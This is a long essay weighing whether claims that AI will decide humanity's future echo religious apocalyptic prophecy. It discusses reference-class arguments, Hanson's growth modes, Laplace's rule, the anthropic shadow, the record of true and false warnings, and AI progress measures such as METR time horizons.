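Yudkowsky had described this way of predicting years earlier, in an argument on LessWrong, a forum about rationality. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a user called taw wrote that people had often believed a new world was coming, good or evil, and had been wrong every time, so he gave superhuman AI a very low probability. Yudkowsky replied that this amounted to a rule that nothing ever happens for the first time, which would have excluded the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

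Perpetual motion machines came up in the discussion as a counterexample, because before 1903 every attempt to build one had failed, as had every attempt to build a powered aeroplane. But physics gave independent reasons why perpetual motion was impossible, while birds showed that something heavier than air could fly. Yudkowsky took this to support his point that people could have told the two apart without hindsight.

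He described his own method as "trying to understand patterns on a sufficiently deep level for them to be stable". He then projects those patterns forward to make general, qualitative predictions without specific dates. *The Problem* contains an example that fits this method. Once people have automated a computational task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than humans. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. If the pattern is stable, AI will not stop at the human level in other work either, but the pattern cannot be used to predict when AI will reach that level.

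The method depends on correctly judging that a pattern is deep and stable, and Marx thought he had found such a pattern in history. Leaving out the date also removes the easiest way for outsiders to catch a mistake. Yudkowsky has not always left out the date. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) reports that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer adds, fairly, that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

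### Apocalypse and extinction

Another proposed difference is in what people predict rather than how they reach the prediction. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan recalls arguing in a 2020 book that human extinction is a distinctly modern idea, which earlier writers had confused with religious apocalypse. On his account, an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe. In the Christian version, God judges everyone and rewards the good, and history turns out to have had a point. Extinction ends the moral order permanently, because the only creatures known to care about right and wrong disappear, and the physical universe carries on with no tendency of its own to bring about what they valued.

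If Moynihan is right, critics cannot treat the fear of extinction as a renamed fear of the Last Judgement, and they need some other reason to put the two in the same reference class. He has since added that religious expectations can still distort how people think about extinction, though he does not conclude that the danger is unreal.

The distinction fits AI less neatly than it fits an asteroid. MacAskill points out in his Forethought essay that if AI systems killed everyone, they would probably build a growing civilisation of their own, so something might still pursue goals and perhaps value things after humanity was extinct. Lock-in without extinction is even further from Moynihan's second category, because a regime that imposed one moral code on the whole future would, in a sense, be completing a moral order.

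Even where the distinction fits perfectly, it does not show that a prediction is reliable. Suppose two people announce that an asteroid will end human life in 2090. One has measured its orbit, and the other had a dream. Both predict the same extinction, without any cosmic purpose, but only the first prediction deserves attention, because it is based on measurement.

A defender could reply that content matters indirectly, because people may accept a promise of justice and eternal life out of a wish for it to be true, and hardly anyone wants extinction. This removes wishful thinking as a source of error but leaves others, such as the appetite for frightening stories that Landau-Taylor describes. In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) observes that people also predict doom outside religion, and that predictions of doom have always failed so far. Yudkowsky's old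 forecast about nanotechnology involved no judgement or redemption, and 2010 passed without the event it predicted.

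## The case that AI claims are new but carry a religious pattern

Moynihan suspects that religious expectations distort how people discuss the risks of AI, though he calls those risks "very real". On this third view, the claim that AI makes this era decisive may be sound, since it concerns machines that no earlier prophet could have known about. But many of the people making it grew up in cultures that have imagined the end of history for two thousand years. Those inherited expectations can lead people to add details the evidence does not support or to hold the claim more firmly than they should.

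Anyone defending this view has to show that the pattern exists. They also have to show that people inherited it, because two groups can arrive at similar ideas independently when the subject suggests them.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and the ancient apocalypses

The most detailed evidence comes from *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. He found that popular books about robotics and AI share three elements with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings to live there in purified bodies.

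*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares ancient texts such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and the Book of Revelation with modern ones, mainly two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and two by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, published between 1988 and 2005. The ancient writers felt alienated because evil powers made good people suffer, while Moravec and Kurzweil feel alienated because human beings learn slowly, forget quickly and die. The ancient writers expected God to give the faithful glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to copy their minds into machines and live on as software. They also think future computers could simulate dead people so closely that the copy would be as good as the original. Both groups consider the outcome certain, either because God has planned it or because technology advances exponentially.

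Resurrection is the most telling of these parallels because a forecast of faster computers does not by itself imply that anyone will bring back the dead, so the idea must have come from somewhere else. Kurzweil acknowledges the connection with religion and describes his work as a "spiritual quest". Other writers fit the religious pattern less well. Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci also discusses, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Even Moravec wrote that superintelligence is not perfection.

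Geraci compares Japan with America to show that culture shaped these expectations. When robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Geraci found religion in Japanese robotics, but not the promise of escape from the body into a virtual heaven. If technology alone produced this promise, the promise should have been as prominent in Japan as in America. But two countries are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides religion.

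Geraci says his argument holds whether or not the predictions are accurate, because the books influence what the public and governments expect. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, and 30% of the robotics enthusiasts in Geraci's survey had read at least one book of this kind. But when Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these ideas, so the ideas may have mattered more to the field's audience than to its engineers.

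The larger limitation of Geraci's comparison is that Moravec and Kurzweil are enthusiasts. Someone can worry about who will control the strongest AI systems, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do, without feeling alienated from the body or hoping to leave it. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the promises made for AI but much weaker evidence about the warnings.

The computing scholar Syed Mustafa Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, criticises Geraci for writing of "our" religious concerns when he means those of the white, Christian West, and for overlooking race and Christian hostility to Islam. Joachim of Fiore, for example, a twelfth-century monk whose prophecies influenced later millenarian movements, cast the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist. Ali suggests that talk of existential risk from AI may help to maintain white dominance. Like Wakefield's comparison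 with climate politics, Ali's argument concerns how people use the warnings and doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

### Hope and despair in two communities

*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) reports the anthropologist Beth Singler's argument that anxiety underlies both the hopes and the fears about AI. Her contribution to the symposium, in the journal *Zygon*, compares a hopeful community with a despairing one.

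The hopeful event was a transhumanist conference at a British university. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. About sixty people came, mostly young white men. One speaker called for phasing out suffering by redesigning people to be happier from birth. Participants then discussed descendants who would leave Earth and might not be recognisably human. When Singler suggested that the group's search for an ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, the participants strongly denied it.

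LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, was the despairing one. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare would have reason to punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. It could simulate their minds and punish them for ever. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had caused some readers psychological damage. The idea became known as "Roko's basilisk", and users compared it to the hell they had heard about at Sunday school.

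The basilisk closely resembles divine punishment, but AI warnings usually describe AI killing people regardless of what they deserve. Anxiety is weak evidence of a religious pattern, since people with good reason to expect a disaster would also be anxious.

In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, about 84% of respondents held no religious views, but only about 30% came from families without religious beliefs. Most of them could therefore have absorbed religious expectations from their families. But so could many people who dismiss the danger from AI, which makes it hard to attribute the difference between the two groups to religion.

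### Perfect minds and unlimited power

Moynihan considers it trite to say that AI forecasts resemble apocalyptic prophecies, because many cultures have had them. He finds a more specifically Christian pattern in the belief that history is the perfecting of mind, that this perfection is inevitable or near, and that its arrival endangers everything human. The link between perfection and death is partly an accident of language. The Greek *teleios*, "perfect", is related to both *telos*, "end", and *teleute*, "to finish" or "to die". Christian theologians turned the link into doctrine by teaching that Christ was perfected by dying and that the deserving find perfection only in death.

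Believers have repeatedly disagreed about whether to hurry toward perfection. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection". In the Middle Ages, the Brethren of the Free Spirit tried to become divine at once by casting off morality. In the twentieth century, the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that technology was building a planetary mind, and wrote that its triumph required the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Moynihan sees the same split between people who want to pause AI and "accelerationists" who want it to advance unhindered.

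Some people say openly that they want to hasten the climax. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argues that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should embrace it. It also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he does not mind being replaced by a better organism, but worries that the organism won't be better. If that is his considered view, he and Sutton disagree more about what present methods would put in humanity's place than about whether humanity should last forever. What those methods would produce is a partly technical question that we cannot answer from the history of theology.

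Moynihan's other main parallel is about omnipotence. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a God who could manipulate matter and minds without any constraint. They distinguished what God has chosen to do from everything God could do. Moynihan compares this to the distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. The fears sound alike, but AI researchers can experiment on weaker systems first, which theologians had no way to do.

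### Which features belong to which claim

In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (eds. Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the sociologist James Hughes observes that religions almost never predict an end without a redemption. Even in the Norse myth of Ragnarok, where gods and humans are defeated, a new earth appears and a few survivors live in peace. Like Moynihan, he treats the fear of a final catastrophe with nothing good after it as largely modern. Warnings that AI will kill everyone therefore lack redemption, the feature that mattered most to religious believers.

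The parallels are easier to judge once the two kinds of claim are apart:

| Feature | Warnings of doom | Promises of abundance |
|---|---|---|
| The transformation is near | Usually | Usually |
| A mind of overwhelming power | Yes | Yes |
| A few people have a special part in the outcome | Often | Sometimes |
| Nobody can prevent the outcome | Rarely, since most warnings aim to prevent it | Often |
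| History reaches a final, perfect state | Only as the alternative to doom | Often |
| Escape from the body, immortality, resurrection | No | Often |
| Some people are saved and others left behind | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Judgement according to moral merit | Only in oddities such as Roko's basilisk | No |
| A revelation from God | No | No |

The clearest example of people being left behind is Moravec's prediction, which Hughes quotes, that faster-growing minds may eat those who linger on Earth and use their matter for other purposes.

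Most of the religious pattern is in the promises. Warnings and promises both describe a powerful new mind that will arrive soon, but anyone who expected superintelligence soon would say that, whatever their upbringing. Ali points out that people present AI as a threat to human existence and a source of superabundance at the same time. Someone who believes that misaligned AI would kill everyone and that aligned AI would bring paradise has adopted much more of the pattern than someone who believes only the first.

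### Löwith, Blumenberg and the idea of progress

In the mid-twentieth century, two German philosophers argued about whether a religious ancestry discredits a modern idea. Karl Löwith, in *Meaning in History* (1949), held that modern interpretations of history are "Christian in derivation and anti-Christian in result". Classical thinkers had seen history as recurring cycles, but Christians saw it as moving towards salvation at the end of time. Modern believers in progress gave up God but still saw history as moving towards a goal. Löwith concluded that progress is merely secularised eschatology, and that modern people are wrong to think their age is independent of its religious past.

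Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964, and *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* sets out his position at length. He argued that the idea of progress grew out of people's experience and was not taken from Christianity. Medieval Christians waited for an end that kept failing to arrive, and people gradually came to see history as something they made themselves through accumulating discoveries and inventions. But Christianity had taught people to expect an answer to every question, including what history is for. When the faith weakened, the expectation remained, and people looked to progress to meet it. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", because a new idea takes over a role that an old one has left empty. In his view, the idea of progress became irrational only when people used it to answer questions it was not suited to.

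Moynihan illustrates this with Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist who was still distressed that the universe would eventually run down. People feel cheated of something only if part of them still expects it. Torbidoni (2020) thinks Löwith and Blumenberg were partly answering different questions. Blumenberg was explaining what historical causes produced the idea of progress, while Löwith was asking where modern thinkers got the notion that history has a goal, so both could be right.

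Applied to AI, Löwith's thesis would mean that the expected triumph of machine intelligence is the Kingdom of God without God, and that people who reject the faith have lost their grounds for expecting it. This is true only if the faith supplied those grounds, as it may have for someone who looks forward to seeing dead relatives again in a simulation. The thesis doesn't affect MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of how fast AI research effort could grow, because that estimate rests on measurements.

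Blumenberg's account is more useful because it separates a forecast from the meaning people attach to it. A forecast that AI will soon outperform human researchers can be judged on its own evidence. The danger comes when people also use the forecast to explain how history ends and what would make it worthwhile. Moynihan sees this in the hope that aligned AI will bring history to a perfect conclusion, and in the ambition to fill the universe with conscious life. Theologians once assumed that the universe was already full of life, because they believed God had made the best possible world. Astronomers have found no sign of other minds, and some writers on AI now treat filling the universe as humanity's task.

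On this account, permanence is the part of the pivotality claim that most needs scrutiny. It has the least evidence behind it, and a Christian culture would prepare people to believe it, since nobody can reverse the Last Judgement, though that does not make it false. Moynihan maintains that history will go on without any final state as long as there are rational agents to revise their values. But this assumes that those agents remain free to revise them, which value lock-in would prevent.

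### Hughes's four errors

Hughes offers a way to look for distortion without first deciding whether a forecast is true. He sorts millenarian movements by what they think people can do. Premillennialists, such as Miller's followers, expect everything to get worse until God intervenes, at a time nobody can influence. Amillennialists believe the new age has already begun through some institution, as Catholics did of the Church and some foreign communists did of Stalin's Soviet Union. Postmillennialists think people must accomplish something before the new age can come. Some American abolitionists believed this, and Hughes finds a secular version in Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Messianic movements expect a particular leader or group to play the decisive part.

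Kurzweil is close to the premillennialists because he insists that technological trends have continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions. Researchers who believe humanity will flourish only if they solve alignment in time are closer to the postmillennialists. A company that believes it must build superintelligence first because it trusts nobody else would lean towards messianism.

Hughes derives four errors from these types: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, the fatalist belief that nothing anyone does will matter, and the messianic belief that one's own group has a unique historical role. He admits that any of these attitudes can be correct, so a gloomy forecast is not necessarily biased. Fear was warranted during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and humanity would be helpless against a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars.

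He advises people to check whether they are ignoring evidence that would calm or alarm them. They should also ask what politics and collective action could change, since he thinks all four errors lead people to underestimate this. He warns against dividing the world into friends and enemies, and recommends regulating whole fields of technology rather than singling out particular scientists or companies as villains. Campaigners who want governments to slow AI development follow his advice about politics, even if they get other things wrong.

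Hughes also compares Kurzweil with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 called on the world to voluntarily give up research into genetics, robotics and nanotechnology because it could destroy humanity. The two agreed on which technologies were coming and when, but that forecast was compatible with either disaster or paradise, and they disagreed about which to expect.

### A template that fits too much

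*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) lists six stages of a millenarian story: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, an intervention that saves humanity, and utopia. Thelot matches each stage to something people say about AI, and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as expressions of "repressed ancient anxieties". This argument is open to the obvious objection that a loose enough template will fit any large claim about the future.

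The match depends on combining different people's beliefs. The prophecy that AI will free humans from their mortal bodies comes from enthusiasts such as Kurzweil, while the warning that it threatens human survival comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The stages are also broad enough to fit almost any danger people might avert. Thelot allows the intervention to be secular, giving the example of scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Most of the stages are present, on a smaller scale, when a doctor tells a patient that his inflamed appendix will kill him unless a surgeon removes it.

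Geraci is more careful, but he too identified the religious pattern only after the AI claims had appeared. He grants that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots. A stricter test would look for features of the claims that the technology does not require, then check whether people from other religious traditions leave them out. Resurrection is one such feature, and Geraci's work on Japan begins the comparison with other traditions.

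Hughes's examples make it harder to prove that Kurzweil inherited his hopes from Christianity. Buddhist scriptures foretell an age in which people will live for thousands of years and wishing trees in the public squares will provide whatever they need, and such hopes inspired a series of uprisings in China. If people far from Christianity also dreamed of long life and plenty, Kurzweil could have arrived at the same hopes independently. Where the hopes came from matters little to Hughes, who wants to correct a bias whatever its origin, but it matters a good deal to Löwith and Moynihan, whose arguments depend on whether ideas were inherited.

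The belief that history has one irreversible conclusion is more likely to have been inherited from religion. Hindu and Buddhist traditions instead describe a universe that is destroyed and created again in cycles, and people in the classical world also thought in cycles. People raised in those traditions might be slower to assume that what AI settles will be permanent. Geraci wrote in 2010 that scholars had no idea how India's religious traditions might affect the development of robots there.

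## What a record of failed prophecies can prove

People have often believed, whatever their reasons, that history was about to change permanently, and they have been wrong many times. The simplest argument against the claim that AI makes this era decisive relies only on a count of such predictions and how they turned out, so it requires no theory of religion or opinion about computers.

### taw's argument

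The LessWrong user taw made this argument in 2010, in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*. His target was belief in the singularity, an upheaval that machines more intelligent than people would bring about. The argument has five steps:

1. People have very often believed that a new world was coming, good or evil.
2. None of those beliefs came true.
3. Belief in the singularity is another belief of this kind.
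4. People who reason from the details of their own case usually reach a biased estimate, so the details should not move anyone far from the record.
5. The singularity is therefore very improbable.

taw also classed the singularity with beliefs in almost omnipotent beings, which have the same record. He treated cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later medicine will revive them, in the same way. To him it was one more promise of eternal life, and it also relied on technology that is nowhere near existing, a kind of prediction he thought had a tiny rate of success. He invited readers to find a class in which these ideas did well, and doubted that they could.

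Roko, the forum user known for Roko's basilisk, explained why counting how similar cases turned out can help predict a new one. Things that look alike on the surface tend to share underlying properties, and those properties determine what happens to them, so a forecaster can predict an outcome without understanding its cause. If the rule for which cases count is simple, the forecaster also has little room to pick cases that favor a preferred answer.

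taw accepted that extraordinary things happen, but he thought people could hardly ever predict them. His example was the fall of the Soviet Union, which many people later called inevitable. Another user objected that everyone he knew in the intelligence services in the late 1980s had expected it within ten years. When Hanson, an economist who features below, asked whether anyone had documented this, the user made enquiries and came back with anecdotes and two firm predictions, one of them made more or less after the fact. He also learned that some analysts who claimed to have foreseen the collapse had elsewhere predicted that the Soviet Union would overtake the West. People can inflate a record of successes by remembering selectively, just as they can a record of failures.

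### Reference class tennis

Readers soon proposed reference classes that supported the other side. One put the singularity among enormous changes in society, many of which have happened. Another compared cryonics to heart transplants and resuscitation, which save people doctors would once have given up for dead, but admitted that the heart, unlike the brain, is basically a pump. A third grouped taw's own scepticism with beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and said such beliefs had a success rate of zero.

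Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he offers his own reference class for self-improving AI, which consists of the origin of life and the point at which human design began to do what only evolution had done before. Anyone who had expected things to continue as before would have been badly wrong both times. But he doesn't trust this comparison either, because people will only learn afterwards which class was the right one. If one AI system suddenly improves itself beyond all rivals, they will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it was like the invention of farming. If nothing happens, they will say it was like the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel.

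Yudkowsky accepts the outside view where experiments support it. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days early. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished them one day before, as they said they usually had. They would have predicted more accurately by ignoring their plans and relying on when they had usually finished.

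He argues that this works because the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble each other, and similar forces are at work in all of them. Predicting the next essay is like drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. He says self-improving AI did not come from the same barrel as Daniel's prophecy.

The requirement about resemblance is not enough for Yudkowsky to separate AI forecasts from failed prophecies. Miller's biblical arithmetic has very little in common with the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, and a forecast of AI progress is closer to that model than Miller's arithmetic was. If the class of failed prophecies is already this mixed, AI forecasts fit it as well as some existing members do. Yudkowsky therefore has to rely on the requirement about forces. The physical processes certainly differ, but a readiness to believe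 that one's own time is special could mislead people about any subject.

Some long-range forecasts based on the record have also done well. A user in taw's thread said that people had repeatedly expected shortages of coal, food or oil to end economic growth, but that anyone who ignored the details and assumed growth of 2–3% a year would have been right. Yudkowsky suspected that the user had picked convenient cases. He asked what someone using the same method would have predicted about nuclear weapons, the moon landing or the internet before they existed.

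### Hanson's jumps in growth

The economist Robin Hanson also prefers to start from past cases, but his lead to a very different forecast from taw's. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world economic output over two million years. Direct figures cover only the last century or two, so earlier figures come from population estimates, on the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence.

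In his preferred version of the model, three eras of steady exponential growth fit the data well. Output doubles about every 224,000 years in the hunting era, about every 909 years in the farming era, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The industrial figure is shorter than the roughly 15 years the real economy was taking to double, because the model treats the transition to industry as unfinished. Growth sped up more than a hundredfold from each era to the next. If the next jump is of similar size, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

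Hanson presented the idea to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* in 2008. He used the observed 15-year doubling time and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times to predict that the economy would double in a week to a month, though those figures give about three weeks to three months. He reasoned that only an innovation affecting almost everything could have such an effect, and that the most likely candidate was a machine able to replace human workers, whose time and attention are the scarcest thing in the economy. He expected such machines to be copies of scanned human brains, which is not how AI has developed since.

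Two people who both distrust inside-view reasoning can therefore disagree completely. The record taw uses makes a new world very improbable. Hanson wrote in the abstract of a later version of his paper that the record he used "weakly suggests" a new era of growth within a century.

The record is much too short to give a date. Hanson tried assuming that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven under farming. By 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry, which made the next jump "already overdue". Animal brains, whose growth he treats as a still earlier era, doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, which would put the jump at around 2075. His paper had given 1976 and 1996 as dates for the jump.

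It is also uncertain whether growth came in sudden jumps. In a discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI* on LessWrong, several people argued that growth had accelerated smoothly, as a larger population produced more ideas and those ideas supported a larger population. One cited estimates that the British economy grew by 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, far faster than an ordinary farming society, and then by about 2% a year until the early twentieth century. A defender of sudden jumps conceded that the picture was less clear than he had thought. Hanson had tested one smoothly accelerating curve. Its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his own models, and it implied that world output would become infinite in 2004.

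The way Hanson chose his cases makes a new jump in growth look more likely than it may be. He started from jumps that happened, so he left out great innovations that produced none. By his own account, fire, writing and computers did not change the growth rate of their era. If he had started from great innovations instead, he would have found that they hardly ever produce a jump.

Even if Hanson is right, his reference class supports only part of the pivotality claim. It gives a reason to think change could soon become extremely fast, but no reason to think the results will last. Farming transformed human life and then industry transformed it again, so a later era might transform whatever AI brings about.

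### Putting numbers on the record

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple way to turn a record into a probability. If s of n past cases were successes, the chance that the next one succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The formula follows from assuming, before seeing any cases, that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so even a long run of failures never brings the estimate to zero.

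Suppose, with invented counts, that people have predicted a new world 200 times and have always been wrong. Laplace's rule gives the next prediction a 1/202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%. Now suppose that experts have issued ten warnings about dangerous technologies and that two came true. The rule gives the next warning a 3/12 chance, or 25%. The prediction that AI will soon transform or destroy the world could belong to either class, and its estimated probability is about fifty times as high in the second.

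The rule also treats the cases as independent, like coin tosses, but prophecies are not. Miller's followers based successive dates on the same calculation, and centuries of Christian forecasts drew on the same few books of the Bible. Nobody knows how many independent sources the 200 failures came from, but if there were only 20, the estimate rises from 0.5% to 1/22, or about 4.5%.

The result also depends on the starting probability. With no cases at all, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half, which is absurdly high for most claims about the fate of humanity. MacAskill starts at 1 in 100 million, which is low enough to justify scepticism without counting any failed prophecies.

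Strong evidence could raise even the 0.5% substantially. That probability corresponds to odds of 1 to 201, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise the odds to 100 to 201, or a probability of about 33%. The record is therefore decisive only if the particular evidence about AI is nearly worthless. taw believed that inside-view arguments in general are nearly worthless, but a list of failed prophecies cannot establish this. Establishing it would require comparing the arguments behind the failures with the arguments behind predictions that came true.

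One participant in taw's thread asked for an explicit collection of large, long-term forecasts about science and technology, with their results. He pointed out that someone who gave cryonics a 5% chance of working would be overconfident by this standard only if clearly fewer than 5% of similar forecasts had come true.

### The missing successes

If a prophecy of human extinction had come true, no historian would have been left to record it. Anyone who examines the record will therefore find only failures, whether such prophecies are usually right or usually wrong. This selection effect makes the count of failures weaker evidence against new prophecies. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this point against Ryan Briggs, who had argued that people now predicting the end of the world would look as foolish as their predecessors.

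But most of the failed prophecies did not predict extinction. Miller's followers expected to meet Christ, and Marx expected workers to enjoy the society that followed the revolution. If either had been right, many people would have noticed. A partial catastrophe, such as the famine Ehrlich expected in the 1970s, would also have left billions of witnesses. Value lock-in would leave witnesses too, unless it came with extinction. The selection effect therefore cannot explain why taw found no successes among predictions of a new world.

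Even for extinction, long survival may be evidence that the risk is low. Thomas (2024) argues this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, against several researchers who think the selection effect makes history a poor guide. Max Tegmark and Bostrom, for example, wrote in 2005 that the Earth's long survival could not rule out that typical planets are sterilised every thousand years or so. They reasoned that if intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, any observers will find themselves on a planet that happened to survive that long.

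Thomas compares this reasoning to a woman fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only big fish, but she can't conclude that the pond has no small ones, because the net could not have caught them. He thinks the comparison is misleading, because the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with which fish are in the pond, whereas whether anyone is alive today depends heavily on how dangerous the past was.

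A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose humanity has been through twenty dangerous periods, and the chance of extinction was either 10% in every period or 0.1% in every period. The probability of surviving all twenty is about 12% at the higher risk and 98% at the lower. Survival is about eight times as probable if the risk was low, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. Thomas adds that an observer on Mars, who was never in danger, would draw the same conclusion from watching the Earth.

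Thomas also considers disasters that only sometimes kill everyone, such as supervolcano eruptions. Survivors will on average find fewer past eruptions than the true rate implies, which suggests that they should raise their estimate of the rate. But their survival also suggests that eruptions are rare. He shows that the two effects cancel out, so survivors can use the rate they observe, provided the record is long enough.

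If Thomas is right, the sceptic regains some of the evidence that the selection effect seemed to remove. But his model assumes that the risk stays the same from one generation to the next, so it is unclear how much of that evidence applies to AI. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's long survival to estimate the risk from natural causes, which earlier humans also faced, and leaves out human-made dangers such as nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of years without a fatal asteroid are good evidence that the risk from asteroids is low, but almost no evidence about the risk from machines that did not exist during that time.

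A different induction suggests that danger is rising. *Memetic Judo #1*, a list of replies to people who dismiss AI warnings as doomsday prophecy, borrows the idea of a technological "blast radius" from the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy. A sword does more damage than a club, an exploding munitions factory can flatten a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities. If the trend continues, some technology will eventually be able to reach everyone. But as with taw's argument, the trend does not show whether AI is that technology.

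### Coffee and cigarettes

A single false alarm shows only that some alarms are false, yet people who invoke the record of failed prophecies often mention only one or two cases. In one version that spread online, AI will be harmless because rulers and moralists once feared coffee, which turned out to be harmless. But people have also warned of dangers that were real. Some warned of a second world war, and some warned about tobacco and leaded petrol long before governments took enough notice. Coffee is also a poor example of a false alarm, because people did plot revolutions in coffee houses, as kings had feared.

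Those who worry about AI sometimes make the same mistake in reverse. They point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms less than a day before Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could do it. This is a good reason not to be certain that something is impossible, but experts have also correctly called perpetual motion impossible.

A sceptic can accept all this and answer that what matters is which kind of case is more common. The fact that some past warnings were false, or that some were true, is not enough to predict whether a new warning is true. Anyone who uses the record as evidence must show that one kind outnumbers the other, and two examples, coffee and cigarettes, are too few to show that.

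Researchers have counted more modest warnings. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes Allan Mazur's study of 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher had listed the controversies in the 1970s, so Mazur could judge the warnings with decades of hindsight. He found that 18 were valid and 13 were not. Laplace's rule would give the next warning of this kind a 19/33 chance of being valid, or about 58%.

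Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. They found only four clear false alarms, among them the American response to swine flu in 1976 and the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin. About a third of the cases were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. The four do not include every false alarm among the 88, because Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm only if a government had acted on it. They therefore left out the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

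Larger dangers are harder to count, as a short list in *Memetic Judo #1* illustrates. Its compiler, Will Petillo, recalled four warnings with strong scientific support, about overpopulation, the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. He judged the first false and the other three true but wholly or mostly averted. If those three count as successes, as he counted them, Laplace's rule gives 67%. If only disasters that happened count, it gives 17%. Deciding whether an averted disaster would otherwise have occurred requires examining the physics or the politics of the case, so the outside view comes to depend on an inside view.

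The size of the predicted event also affects which record is relevant. The warnings Mazur studied concerned threats to public health, and more than half were sound. The predictions Landau-Taylor listed in Palladium, from nuclear war to a planet too hot for human life, concerned the end of civilisation, and civilisation has not ended. A warning that AI will cause serious harm resembles the first group, but the claim that AI will settle the whole human future is closer to the second, so its defenders cannot use Mazur's success rate to support it.

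## Growth curves in AI and in earlier forecasts

Some earlier forecasters had measurements of growth, which defenders of the AI claim say earlier prophets lacked. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted an equation to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the population would approach infinity in November 2026. Their equation matched the past well and stayed roughly right for another forty years. How far the AI curves improve on it depends partly on what each curve measures.

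### Compute, test scores and task length

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that training compute for the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. But compute measures what a company puts into a model, and a model trained with a great deal of compute can still perform disappointingly.

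Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published it in early 2025, the best model answered 8% correctly. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, which may account for some of the gain. Scores rose by an average of about three percentage points a month, and at that pace models would pass 100% before the end of 2027. The curve must therefore flatten soon, even if models keep improving as fast as before.

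METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure with no such ceiling. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and then give the same tasks to AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person rather than the model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of the best models at about 110 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. For more recent models, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

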